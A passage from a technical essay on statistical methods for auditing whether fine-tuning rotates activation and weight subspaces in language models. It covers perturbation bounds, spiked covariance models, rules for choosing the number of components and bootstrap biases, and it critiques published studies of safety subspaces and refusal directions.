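The theorem has to hold for every error matrix of a given size, including one that rotates the tenth eigenvector directly towards the eleventh. Sampling error spreads over many pairs of directions, so the actual rotation is usually much smaller than the bound.

A standard approximation gives the typical rotation. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, restate results by Paul that contain it as a special case. For normally distributed data and small errors, the squared cosine between the i-th estimated eigenvector and the j-th true one averages

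λᵢλⱼ / (n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²)

With λᵢ = 1/i, this becomes ij/(n(j − i)²). For the top component, summing over all other directions gives a squared sine of 0.021, or an angle of about 8 degrees, compared with 32 degrees from the bound.

For k = 10, the terms that connect the top ten directions with all the others add up to about 678/500 = 1.36, out of a possible 10 (calculated here). The average squared cosine between the estimated and true subspaces is therefore about 0.86, even though the bound is uninformative. The tenth eigenvector alone contributes 0.51 of the 1.36, which means roughly half of its squared length lies outside the true subspace, although the approximation is crude for errors that large. Most of the ten-dimensional subspace is accurate, but the largest principal angle would be around 45 degrees even without fine-tuning.

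A small gap may be one reason for the low overlaps that Sharma and colleagues found between planes in an unchanged model when they resampled the prompts. An auditor can measure this effect by comparing subspaces computed from two halves of the prompts. Resampling can also provide intervals for eigenvectors, though this has its own complications.

### What a bound can support

Because sin θₖ equals the projector distance in the operator norm, it obeys the triangle inequality. Let D be the observed distance between the base and fine-tuned subspaces, and let e₁ and e₂ be upper bounds on the estimation error in each checkpoint. The true distance then lies between D − e₁ − e₂ and D + e₁ + e₂. These constructed cases use the same error in both checkpoints:

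| Error in each checkpoint | Observed distance | True distance | What the auditor can claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.35 | The subspace turned by at most 21° |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 | It turned by at least 14° and at most 41° |
| 0.53 | 0.90 | 0 to 1 | Nothing |

An upper bound on rotation can support a claim that the subspace persisted, if the bound is small enough for the auditor's purpose. To support a claim that the subspace shifted, the observed distance must exceed the sum of the errors in the two estimates. In the power-law example with 500 prompts, the errors for the top component are 0.53 each. Their sum exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so even two perpendicular estimates wouldn't show a shift. With about 2,300 prompts, the errors fall to 0.25 each, and an observed rotation of more than 30 degrees would be enough.

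If each error bound holds with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90%. The sum of the two bounds is also looser than necessary when both checkpoints receive the same prompts, because part of the sampling error then moves the two subspaces in the same way, and the triangle inequality does not account for this.

The bound is useful only for the true subspaces, which are unknown. Applying the theorem directly to the two estimated covariance matrices, with their difference as E, would bound the angle between the two estimated subspaces, but the auditor can compute that angle exactly.

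### When there are more dimensions than prompts

For one type of spectrum, the spiked model, statisticians can state the accuracy of the top component without an unspecified constant. In this model, all eigenvalues equal a common background variance except for a few larger ones, called spikes. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* credits the model to Johnstone.

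Let h be the height of a spike, meaning its extra variance as a multiple of the background variance, and let γ = d/n. As d and n grow together, the squared cosine between the estimated and true eigenvectors approaches the following limit, in the version that Johnstone and Yang give for data that need not be normal:

(1 − γ/h²) / (1 + γ/h) if h > √γ, and 0 otherwise

An audit with 4,096 dimensions and 512 prompts has γ = 8. For a spike with h = 10, the squared cosine between a sample's top component and the true direction is (1 − 0.08)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.51, so the cosine is 0.715. The top components of two independent samples each have this cosine with the true direction, and their remaining parts are nearly orthogonal because there are thousands of dimensions. The cosine between the two components is therefore about 0.715 × 0.715 = 0.51.

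| Prompts | γ | Angle between the estimate and the truth | Cosine between two independent estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | 100 | 90° | 0.00 |
| 128 | 32 | 66° | 0.16 |
| 512 | 8 | 44° | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 25° | 0.82 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 13° | 0.95 |

With 512 prompts, if a spike is lower than √8 = 2.83, the top component is no closer to the spike's direction than a random vector would be, even though that direction exists in the model. For a spike of height h to pass the threshold, an audit needs more than d/h² prompts, which is 41 for h = 10 but 4,096 for h = 1.

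The size of the largest sample eigenvalue can hide this failure. With no spike and γ = 8, the largest sample eigenvalue is (1 + √8)² = 14.7 times the background variance, so the auditor would see a seemingly large component that consists entirely of noise.

Fine-tuning that only weakens a direction can also appear to rotate it. Suppose fine-tuning halves a spike from h = 10 to h = 5 without changing its direction. With a separate set of 512 prompts for each checkpoint, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.51 in the base checkpoint and 0.26 in the fine-tuned one. The two estimates would have a cosine of √(0.51 × 0.26) = 0.37, compared with 0.51 for estimates from two samples of the base checkpoint. The auditor therefore needs a no-change reference from each checkpoint, as for difference-in-means directions.

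Real activations don't have a flat background, so these figures don't transfer directly to a power-law spectrum. They are still another case where an empty bound would mislead. For h = 10 and 512 prompts, the effective rank is 373 and the perturbation bound, again with C = 1, is 1.9, which rules out no angle. Yet the estimate is 44 degrees from the truth, much closer than a random vector would be.

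### The error-to-gap ratio in practice

All the bounds for the largest angle depend on the ratio of the covariance error to the spectral gap. Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, calls this the trust ratio:

τ = ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The bound on the sine is 2τ, so it is uninformative once τ reaches 1/2, since a sine cannot exceed 1. In the power-law example, τ is 0.27 for k = 1 and 15 for k = 10.

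Rajput studied image and sensor models that should ignore irrelevant changes in their input, such as a slight rotation of a picture. Rajput's method estimates the subspace along which such changes move the model's features, then suppresses it. This helps only if the estimate is good, so Rajput uses τ to decide whether to suppress the subspace fully, partly or not at all.

The ratio predicted the subspace error fairly well. The correlation between them was 0.83 in simulations, 0.92 for rotated pictures of clothing, 0.87 for motion-sensor recordings and 0.69 for product photographs. None of these tests used a language model.

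To calculate τ, Rajput first used a theoretical error that depends on the full number of dimensions. It worked in simulations with 32 dimensions, where it always covered the actual error and was about 1.5 times too large. On real features with 96 to 784 dimensions, it kept τ so high that the method would never have used any estimated subspace, even where doing so improved accuracy. For the product photographs, the resulting τ was 5 to 10 times as large as with the error that Rajput adopted instead. That replacement is the smaller of two numbers:

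- the theoretical error with 4k in place of the number of dimensions
- the operator norm of the difference between the covariance matrices from two halves of the sample

The split-sample number measures how well the covariance matrix reproduces, so it doesn't need an unknown constant. It is about twice the error of the full sample, because each half has fewer examples and the difference between the halves contains the errors of both, whereas averaging them cancels part of those errors. An auditor can therefore halve the number to estimate ‖E‖ (derived here), as long as near-duplicate prompts stay in the same half. Taking the smaller of two estimates is harder to justify, because it favours whichever happens to be too low.

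With the replacement, Rajput treats a subspace as fully trustworthy up to τ = 1. This threshold was calibrated on images of clothing. The perturbation bound at τ = 1 is 2, so the observed correlation, not the theorem, supports the decision to trust the subspace.

A low ratio doesn't make a subspace suitable for its intended use either. For the motion sensors, always suppressing the estimated subspace reduced accuracy at all six sample sizes. Rajput attributes this to overlap between irrelevant directions and those the task needs, which would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

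### A large variance share is not a gap

Researchers often justify a choice of k by how much variance the top components explain. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the vision-language model Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In its activations on 2,560 samples, the top ten components explained 60–70% of the variance, and the curve of explained variance bent at about that point. Gulati and Raval concluded that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

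A spectrum with no distinct gap near k = 10 can produce the same share of variance. If λᵢ = 1/i^1.3 in 4,096 dimensions, the top ten eigenvalues sum to 2.286 and all 4,096 sum to 3.657, so the top ten account for 62.5% of the variance. But the eleventh eigenvalue is 88% as large as the tenth, and with 2,560 samples, the perturbation bound for k = 10 would be about 13.

A subspace can also have a large gap while holding little of the variance. If ten eigenvalues equal 2 and the other 4,086 equal 1, the top ten hold only 0.5% of the variance, but the eigenvalues drop by half after the tenth. How precisely an auditor can locate the subspace depends on the gap, not on how much of the data the subspace describes.

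Gulati and Raval also computed the components from the fine-tuned model's activations rather than from how they differ from the base model's. Those activations also vary with the prompts' subject and wording, so a high share doesn't show that the ten components carry the harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues' results show that variance can be misleading. When they kept only the top ten components of Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225, below random guessing. When they removed only those ten components, accuracy was 0.849.

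### Choosing k

Several published rules choose the number of components automatically, though researchers developed them for other purposes:

- Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, cuts where the ratio between successive singular values is largest. Xu applied this to weight updates during training, where the largest ratio was 1.79 for one model but only about 1.12 for GPT-2. The rule always returns an answer, even when nothing separates the components.
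- Rajput takes the largest absolute gap among k = 4, 8 and 16.
- Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Eigengap*, a study of medical images, count a component as recoverable if its eigenvalue is at least about as large as the covariance error.
- *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses the 90% variance rule described earlier.

Applying these rules to the true eigenvalues in the first power-law example, with 500 prompts, gives very different subspaces (calculated here):

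| Rule | k | Bound on the sine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio | 1 | 0.53 |
| Largest gap among 4, 8 and 16 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Eigenvalue above the covariance error | 7 | 15 |
| 90% of the variance, at most 50 | 50 | 680 |

Only the first choice has a bound below 1. The third rule fails because it compares the error with the eigenvalue instead of the gap to the next eigenvalue. The seventh eigenvalue, 0.143, is larger than the error of 0.133, but it is only 0.018 above the eighth.

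*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) instead keeps the eigenvalues larger than any that pure noise would produce. With retraining, this removed about 80% of BERT-base's parameters and slightly improved its accuracy on some tasks. But the cut-off requires an estimate of the noise variance, and Ettori got the best results with an estimate near the median eigenvalue. With 500 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,597 sample eigenvalues are zero, so the median is zero too. Exceeding the cut-off also doesn't guarantee a gap between one component's eigenvalue and the next.

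For an audit, the error-to-gap ratio is a more direct criterion:

1. Run a separate set of pilot prompts through both checkpoints. Choosing the largest gap in the final data would favour gaps that are large by chance.
2. For each candidate k, divide half the split-sample difference by the observed gap.
3. Keep only values of k for which this ratio is below 1/4 in both checkpoints. The bound on the sine is then below 0.5, or 30 degrees.
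4. Use the same k for both checkpoints, and report the principal angles for k − 1 and k + 1 as well.

The pilot should be about as large as the final sample, or the auditor should rescale the pilot's error by the square root of the ratio of sample sizes. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the subspace should include both of their eigenvectors or neither.

When no k passes, the auditor can instead use a difference-in-means direction, which doesn't need a spectral gap, or test whether a larger subspace contains a smaller one. The proof of the Davis–Kahan theorem also works for containment, with the gap measured from the smallest eigenvalue of the smaller subspace to the largest eigenvalue outside the larger one. In the power-law example with 500 prompts, the bound for the top two components is 1.6. For the angle between the true top two and the estimated top ten, the gap is 1/2 − 1/11 = 0.41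 and the bound falls to 0.65 (derived here).

Containment is a weaker claim, and the level expected by chance is higher. In this example, the top ten components account for 33% of the variance, so a random direction drawn from the activation covariance would have about a third of its squared length in their span.

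## Comparing subspaces of weight matrices

An auditor can also compare the weight matrices themselves. This comparison uses no prompts, so it has no sampling error. Anyone with both checkpoints knows the original matrix W₀ and the update ΔW exactly, apart from rounding. But when two singular values are close, a tiny update can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle, just as a small covariance error can rotate eigenvectors when the spectral gap is small. The update also depends on the random seed, so the same training with another seed would give a different ΔW.

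The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ pairs each input direction vᵢ (a right singular vector) with an output direction uᵢ (a left singular vector), so that Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. Some researchers compare the leading singular vectors of W₀ with those of W₀ + ΔW to see whether fine-tuning rotated the matrix's main directions. Others compare the leading singular vectors of two updates to see whether two training runs changed the matrix in the same directions.

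### A bound for singular vectors

Yu and colleagues extended their theorem to matrices that are neither symmetric nor square, as a variant of a bound that Wedin published in 1972. Let θ₁ to θₖ be the principal angles between the top k right singular vectors of W₀ and those of W₀ + ΔW. With the weight update as the error term,

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ) ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖) · min(√k ‖ΔW‖, ‖ΔW‖_F) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²)

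where ‖ΔW‖ is the operator norm, ‖ΔW‖_F is the Frobenius norm and the σᵢ are the singular values of W₀. The same bound holds for the left singular vectors.

The squares appear because the right singular vectors of W are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, with eigenvalues σᵢ². The update changes W₀ᵀW₀ by W₀ᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW₀ + ΔWᵀΔW, whose operator norm is at most (2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖)‖ΔW‖. Substituting this upper limit for the error term in the symmetric bound gives the version with √k.

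Suppose W₀ is diagonal with singular values 10, 5.00, 4.99 and 1, and ΔW is zero except for two entries of 0.01 that mix the second and third directions. The operator norm of ΔW is 0.01, a thousandth of W₀'s largest singular value, and its Frobenius norm is 0.0141.

| Directions kept (k) | σₖ² − σₖ₊₁² | Bound | Actual largest angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 0.005 | 0° |
| 2 | 0.0999 | 5.7 | 31.7° |
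| 3 | 23.9 | 0.024 | 0° |

No singular value changes by more than 0.007, but the second singular vector rotates by almost 32 degrees. Closely spaced singular values are hard to avoid in real weight matrices. If 1,024 singular values lie between 0 and 10, their average spacing is about 0.01.

An auditor can compute the actual angles between two existing checkpoints, so the bound is mainly useful for training runs that have not been run. In the example, no update with an operator norm of at most 0.01 can turn the top three directions by more than 1.7 degrees.

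The theorem needs a correction when k equals the rank of the matrix, which happens easily with LoRA updates. As printed, it sets the next squared singular value to minus infinity, so the bound on rotation becomes zero. But changing the 1×2 matrix (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) turns its only right singular vector by 36.9 degrees. When the singular vectors do not span the whole space, the auditor should use zero for the next singular value instead.

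### Why singular vectors change more than singular values

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning. The main task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. On a variant with different values for the face cards, accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, and reinforcement learning restored part of the lost accuracy.

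Jin and colleagues found that the singular values of the attention matrices changed by no more than about 0.005. Restoring the singular values from an earlier checkpoint barely changed accuracy, but restoring the singular vectors changed it much more. They concluded that the rotation of the singular vectors matters more than the change in singular values.

Almost any small update would produce this pattern (derived here). In the basis of W₀'s singular vectors, the update ΔW becomes C = UᵀΔWV. To first order, only the diagonal entries of C change the singular values, while the off-diagonal entries rotate the singular vectors. For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, an update with no preferred orientation has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared Frobenius norm on the diagonal of C.

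The restoration experiment has a similar explanation. If the singular values hardly differ between two checkpoints, combining the old singular vectors with the new values gives almost exactly the old matrix. Restoring the vectors therefore undoes the fine-tuning, and restoring the values leaves it in place.

Jin and colleagues also trained a version in which they removed the leading singular directions from each gradient. The top 256-dimensional subspace then turned by 0.00 degrees, compared with 0.84 degrees in ordinary fine-tuning. Even with the leading subspace fixed, accuracy on the changed card game fell by half between the first and last checkpoints they list, from 15.4% to 7.7%. In ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from 16.2% to 4.7%.

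To test whether a measured rotation is specific to the training data, an auditor can multiply ΔW on both sides by random rotation matrices, add the result to W₀ and measure the angles again. The multiplication keeps the singular values of ΔW but randomizes its directions.

### Angles that depend only on the shape of the matrix

Two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space share at least 2k − d dimensions. So when k exceeds d/2, some principal angles between them are zero regardless of what fine-tuning changed, and when k = d, all the angles are zero. An auditor who keeps every singular vector of a square matrix is comparing the whole space with itself, and will always find that the subspace was perfectly preserved.

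Jin and colleagues kept every singular vector, as did Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) in an earlier paper with the same first author, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. The matrices they plotted weren't square, so the angles had to be zero on only one side. The table compares their results on the other side with the angles between unrelated subspaces. For large random subspaces of dimension k in a d-dimensional space, with k below d/2, the sine of the smallest angle is close to 1 − 2k/d, a limit from random matrix theory.

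| First-layer matrix in Llama | Outputs × inputs | Side where every angle must be zero | Smallest angle between unrelated subspaces on the other side | Smallest angle reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention key matrix | 1,024 × 4,096 | Output | 30° | 25–30° |
| Feed-forward up-projection | 14,336 × 4,096 | Input | 25° | 25–30° |

Both papers report angles that rise smoothly from this minimum towards 90 degrees, with almost identical curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They leave the shared pattern as an open question. The calculation in the table suggests that the curves are alike because both resemble the curve for unrelated subspaces.

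Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused this. The row space of the new matrix contains u₁ᵀ(W₀ + ΔW) = σ₁v₁ᵀ + u₁ᵀΔW, so the old direction v₁ lies within ‖ΔW‖/σ₁ of that space. A smallest angle of 25 degrees on the input side would require an update at least 42% as large as W₀ in operator norm (derived here), and the same argument applies to the output side. The later paper also lists rotations of less than one degree for the top 384 directions and 13.9 degrees for the top 512. Adding directions to both subspaces can't increase their smallest angle, so the list and the curve can't both be right if they describe the same matrix and training run. The curves seem more likely to come from an error in the calculation, such as a mismatch between the two matrices.

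Two quick checks would catch such an error. Comparing W₀ with itself should give angles of zero, and comparing it with a random matrix of the same shape shows what angles to expect between unrelated subspaces. Tiny angles can also be inaccurate when computed from their cosines, because the arccosine magnifies rounding errors. The largest single-precision number below 1 corresponds to an angle of 0.02 degrees, and accumulated errors can be several times larger. Computing small angles from their sines avoids this.

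### Rotation inside an unchanged subspace

Jin and colleagues point out that two singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can swap places after a single training step. A vector-by-vector comparison would then show two angles of 90 degrees, although the matrix has hardly changed.

In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image model, on eight classification tasks and compared the subspaces of its attention matrices before and after. For each matrix, they kept enough singular vectors to account for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values. The average squared cosine between the old and new subspaces was above 0.995 in every case. They infer that fine-tuning mostly rotates singular vectors within a subspace that stays the same.

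The number of trainable values implies that the subspaces had about 380 of 1,024 dimensions on average. Random subspaces of that size would have an expected overlap of about 0.37, far below 0.995. But the overlap is an average of about 380 squared cosines, so a shortfall of 0.005 adds up to 1.9, enough for one direction to be missing completely. An auditor interested in a single safety-relevant direction would have to check it separately.

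A model's behaviour can change even when the subspace is perfectly preserved. Ge and colleagues' training method freezes the leading singular vectors U and V and trains only a small matrix S between them, so the new weights are USVᵀ. As long as S has full rank, every principal angle between the old and new subspaces is zero. The model still learned all eight tasks, with an average accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 90.2% for full fine-tuning.

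### Whether safety updates have their own subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, compared updates instead of whole matrices. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and four kinds of update:

- the alignment update, from a base model to its released chat version
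- a safety update, from training the base model on safe answers to sensitive questions
- a harmful update, from training on 4,000 unsafe answers
- a useful update, from training on 20,000 mathematics problems

For each update, they kept enough left singular vectors to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. They measured the overlap between two subspaces by the average squared cosine of their principal angles. The overlap expected by chance is the larger subspace dimension divided by d, the length of the singular vectors, so it can vary from pair to pair.

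If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because both change safety. They change it in opposite directions, but this doesn't affect the measure because ΔW and −ΔW span the same subspace. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped much more with the useful update than with the harmful one.

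The first result may be confounded because the useful and harmful updates both start from the chat model, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a developer's much longer training. That objection doesn't apply to the second result, because Ponkshe and colleagues compare useful and harmful updates that start from the same model with the same safety update.

Overlap above chance is weak evidence that two weight updates share a function, because even unrelated updates should share some directions. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products between the activations entering it and the error signals coming back from its output. Activations vary mostly along a few dimensions whatever the training text, and error signals may do the same. Two runs on the same data with different seeds would provide an upper reference for how much overlap to expect.

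Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the subspaces' effects by fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then keeping only the part of the update that lay in a chosen subspace. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B with half of the dimensions kept.

| Part of the update added to the chat model | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
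| Part in a random subspace | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Part in the top alignment subspace | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Whole update | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The alignment subspace preserved more of the update's effects on both accuracy and harmfulness than a random subspace did. Removing it from the update reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any further. At least in these models, this is good evidence against trying to block harmful training with a filter that removes the leading directions of an alignment or safety update.

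The paper's activation experiment doesn't support its broader conclusion that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". The experiment compared the leading singular subspaces of activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts, but two groups of points can have the same leading directions and still lie on opposite sides of a plane. Cao and colleagues' linear classifier almost always ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

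A single direction also accounts for only 0.02 of the overlap score in a 50-dimensional subspace. The method as described doesn't subtract the mean activation, so the first singular vector probably reflects what all the prompts have in common. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out low-variance directions, a refusal direction computed from a difference in means, or safety subspaces found by other methods.

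### Claims of a stable safety subspace

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They write that the safety subspace "remains largely unchanged during fine-tuning" and is separate from general capabilities. Their method uses it to repair fine-tuned models:

1. Train a safe chat model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, and subtract the resulting weights from the original ones. The difference is the safety vector.
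2. Run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model, and find the leading directions of each layer's output.
3. Project the safety vector onto those directions.
4. Add the result to the fine-tuned model.

After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The repair raised this to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 0.86 to 0.85. With an earlier method that adds the safety vector without the projection, the model refused 51% of the requests and had an accuracy of 0.69.

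The projection is useful, but these results don't measure whether the subspace is stable under fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues take the subspace from the original safe model, so the repair could work even if the fine-tuned model's own subspace had moved. A direct test would extract the subspace again after fine-tuning and report the principal angles between the two. Repeating the repair with a subspace of the same dimension from harmless prompts would show whether the original subspace is specific to safety.

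The two studies are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Zhou and colleagues choose directions by how strongly a layer's output uses them on harmful requests, while Ponkshe and colleagues choose them by how much training changed the weights. A subspace can preserve the useful part of a safety vector and still contain much of what the model needs for mathematics.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues define the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. They report that weight changes along this direction largely preserve safety, while changes perpendicular to it quickly destroy safety. This can be consistent with the projection results, where the alignment subspace preserved harmful effects too, because a direction is much narrower than a subspace of outputs. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an update along one fixed direction has one free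 number, while an update restricted to 40 output directions, about 1% of the total, has 40 × 4,096 = 163,840.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can undo behaviour that a model learned earlier, including safety behaviour and the removal of unwanted capabilities. They hypothesise that early training defines a persistent direction, and that later fine-tuning moves the model back along it.

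A uniformly random baseline for the cosine between weight updates would be even easier to beat than one for activations, because weight matrices have so many entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so a cosine of 0.01 would be 41 standard deviations from zero. If unrelated updates had an effective dimension of 50 on both the input and output sides, the standard deviation would be about 1/√(50 × 50) = 0.02 (derived here, with illustrative dimensions), and the same cosine would be only half a standard deviation from zero. Updates from fine-tuning the same checkpoint on unrelated data, with the same settings, would provide a more realistic baseline.

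## Resampling intervals and how they mislead

An auditor who reports a corrected cosine also needs an interval around it. Formulas for such an interval become unmanageable once the procedure includes choices such as which layer to use. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which treats the available prompts as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. For a comparison of two checkpoints, it works as follows:

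1. Sort the prompts into independent groups, such as all the prompts written from one template or about one topic. Matched pairs stay together.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the original set, with replacement. Some groups then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Use the same draw in both checkpoints, so that errors the checkpoints share stay shared.
4. Repeat every step that the original analysis fitted to the data, including the choice of layer, token position and number of components.
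5. Compute the result, such as a corrected cosine or a length ratio.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a percentile interval.

None of this requires running the model again, provided the auditor saved the activations at every candidate layer and position.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, handled the grouping well. They measured how strongly certain parts of a model influence one another under two different instructions, then computed the angle between the two patterns of influence. Many of their prompts used the same names, so they resampled whole vocabulary groups instead of single prompts, 10,000 times. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, had a similar problem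 when comparing pairs of mathematical concepts. A set of 101 concepts gives 5,050 pairs, but each concept appears in 100 of them, so the pairs aren't independent and Gangloff resampled the concepts instead.

### A bootstrap cosine of 0.71 can be pure noise

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show that a direction is stable. They extract the direction from each resample, measure its cosine with the direction from the full sample and report the average. This average is always fairly high, because the resamples consist of the same prompts as the full sample and inherit its error. The size of the effect follows from the reliability R (derived here):

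1. Scale the full-sample direction so that its expected squared length is 1. Of this, R is signal and 1 − R is noise.
2. In the bootstrap, the full sample plays the part of the population. A resampled direction equals the full-sample direction plus new noise, whose expected squared length is again about 1 − R.
3. The resampled direction therefore has an expected squared length of 1 + (1 − R) = 2 − R.
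4. The new noise is unrelated to the full-sample direction, so the expected dot product of the two directions is 1.
5. Dividing by both lengths gives a cosine of about 1/√(2 − R).

Two resamples also have an expected dot product of 1, but both contain new noise, so their cosine is about 1/(2 − R). With no signal, R is 0, so the earlier formula gives 0.71 and this one gives 0.50. The auditor can solve either formula for R, which is about the cosine that two separate sets of prompts would give.

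| Bootstrap cosine | R, if compared with the full sample | R, if compared between resamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.57 |

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, report bootstrap cosines for refusal directions that they call "highly stable". They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods, and compared the resulting directions. When they resampled their 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts 64 times, the cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

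Nguyen and colleagues don't state which version of the cosine they computed. In a separate test, they compared resampled rankings of model components with the original ranking, so they may also have compared resampled directions with the full-sample direction. In that case, the Qwen cosines correspond to an R between 0 and 0.44, and the lowest are what pure noise would give. If they compared resampled directions with each other, R is between 0.57 and 0.75. Even an R of 0.57 would be surprisingly low for harmful and harmless prompts. With 256 prompts per class, it implies a separation per dimension of about 0.10, compared with at least 0.84 in Varshney's measurements on a smaller Qwen model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal interacts differently with Qwen's early layers. A simpler possibility is that the classes are poorly separated in those layers. If so, a low cosine there between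 two training methods would be weak evidence about the methods.

Their results for Gemma are more robust. In its late layers, the cosine between the directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and from preference optimization (training on preferred versus rejected answers) fell to 0.72. A bootstrap cosine of 0.9 implies an R of at least 0.77. Given the limits for shared prompts in the section on comparing checkpoints, the true directions are then between 20 and 51 degrees apart. So the two methods seem to produce different directions, though how different is uncertain.

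### Comparing a subset with the full set

The same bias appears when researchers check how many prompts they need by comparing subsets with a larger set that contains them. Let R_m be the reliability of a direction from m prompts per class (or m pairs), and R_N that of the full set of N. The errors of the subset and the full set overlap, and their cosine is about

√(R_m / R_N)

For pure noise, the cosine between the direction estimated from a random subset of m samples and the direction estimated from all N equals √(m/N) (derived here). A random subset of 150 from 500 would therefore have a cosine of about 0.55 with the full set even if no direction existed.

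Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran this check for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 matched pairs, then computed directions from 25 random subsets at each of several sizes. For most behaviours, the cosine between the subset directions and the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector, and used 250.

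Let t be the total variance of the pair differences divided by the squared length of the true direction. Then R_m = 1/(1 + t/m), and for a cosine of 0.95 the formula becomes (1 + t/500)/(1 + t/150) = 0.95². This gives t = 24.3, so directions from two separate sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of about R₁₅₀ = 0.86, not 0.95. With 250 pairs per set the cosine would be 0.91, and reaching 0.95 would take about 460.

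A sample of 150 pairs may be enough for steering, since a direction with a reliability of 0.86 has a cosine of about 0.93 with the true one. But an auditor who expected directions from separate samples to have a cosine of 0.95 when nothing had changed would see 0.86 and wrongly report a rotation.

Braun also found that subsets converged faster for behaviours whose individual pair differences pointed in similar directions. A smaller variance ratio t produces both effects. A single pair's difference has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + t) with the true direction, which is 0.20 for t = 24.3. Researchers measuring this cosine should leave the pair out when computing the direction, because otherwise 250 pairs of pure noise would have an average cosine of 1/√250 = 0.06.

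### Intervals for a cosine between checkpoints

When an auditor bootstraps the raw cosine between two checkpoints, each resample adds a second dose of sampling noise, and the two checkpoints share most of it. If both have reliability R, the true cosine is c and the errors have correlation q, then the bootstrap results centre on

(cR + 2q(1 − R)) / (2 − R)

instead of the expected raw cosine, cR + q(1 − R) (derived here). The table applies this to the constructed cases used earlier, with q = 0.95.

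| R | True cosine | Expected raw cosine | Centre of the bootstrap results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

In the last two cases, the raw cosine is already too high, and the bootstrap estimate is even further from the true value. A percentile interval around 0.78 could be narrow enough to look convincing even if fine-tuning had entirely replaced the real direction.

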